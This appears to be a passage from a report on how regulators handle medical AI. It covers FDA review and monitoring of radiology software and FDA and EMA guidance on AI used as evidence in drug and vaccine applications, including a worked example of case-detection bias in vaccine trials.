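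The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA answered that radiologists often can't tell at the time whether the software is right, since it may take a biopsy to distinguish a correct alarm from a false one on a mammogram. Double reading studies and the London test support this answer, because researchers needed follow-up data or a comparison with human readers to find the errors.

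Harrison.ai's plan would have replaced review before sale with monitoring afterwards, but monitoring is the weakest part of the present system. The case for lighter review would be stronger if monitoring improved first. If hospitals routinely linked software results to later diagnoses, as the EDITH trial is meant to make possible in Britain, regulators could catch a bad product within months and would have less reason to examine every application so closely. For now, change plans are a sensible compromise because they speed up predictable updates but keep an outside check on new products. Hospitals need to run their own silent tests under either approach.

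Rules can also be too strict. Requiring a trial that measures deaths would be pointless for software that measures a bone, and the MASAI trial needed 100,000 women just to measure interval cancers. It makes more sense to require prospective evidence where errors are dangerous and hard to notice, such as when a system clears patients without human review. Publishing results by age, sex and ethnicity would cost far less than a trial, and regulators could require it of every company that already has the data.

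### AI in vaccine and drug applications

Developers can also use AI to produce some of the evidence in an application for a new vaccine or drug. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 covers this use, which includes an algorithm used to determine which trial volunteers fell ill. It does not cover AI used to save office work or to discover a product, such as an algorithm that designs an antigen.

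The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role, then assesses the risk. It plans how to show that the model is reliable enough, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. A model that is one of several checks on the volume in each vial poses less risk than one that is the only basis for deciding whether a patient needs monitoring for a deadly side effect.

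A vaccine trial shows why a model's exact use matters. Suppose 100 people fall ill in the comparison group and 10 in an equally large vaccine group, a true efficacy of 90%. A model identifies cases from volunteers' descriptions of their symptoms. If it misses half the cases in both groups, it counts 50 and 5, and the estimate is still 90%. But vaccinated people may have milder symptoms that are harder to recognise. If the model finds 80% of cases in the comparison group and only 50% in the vaccine group, it counts 80 and 5, and the estimate rises to 94%. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this error, so the company would have to test the model separately in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

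The European Medicines Agency takes a similar approach in a paper it adopted in 2024. The agency considers AI in early discovery low-risk, because a bad candidate will usually fail later tests, but expects closer scrutiny if the results become part of the evidence for approval. For late-stage trials, it wants developers to freeze the model before the analysis, so they can't adjust it after seeing who fell ill. In January 2026, the agency and the FDA published ten shared principles for AI in medicine development. These cover topics such as data quality and clear responsibility, but leave the detailed requirements to each regulator.

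A draft European annex from July 2025 would tighten limits on AI in manufacturing. In steps critical to quality or patient safety, it would allow only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input, and it would exclude language models. Osborne Clarke notes that whether the AI Act also applies to AI used in trials or drug development depends on the particular use. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt.
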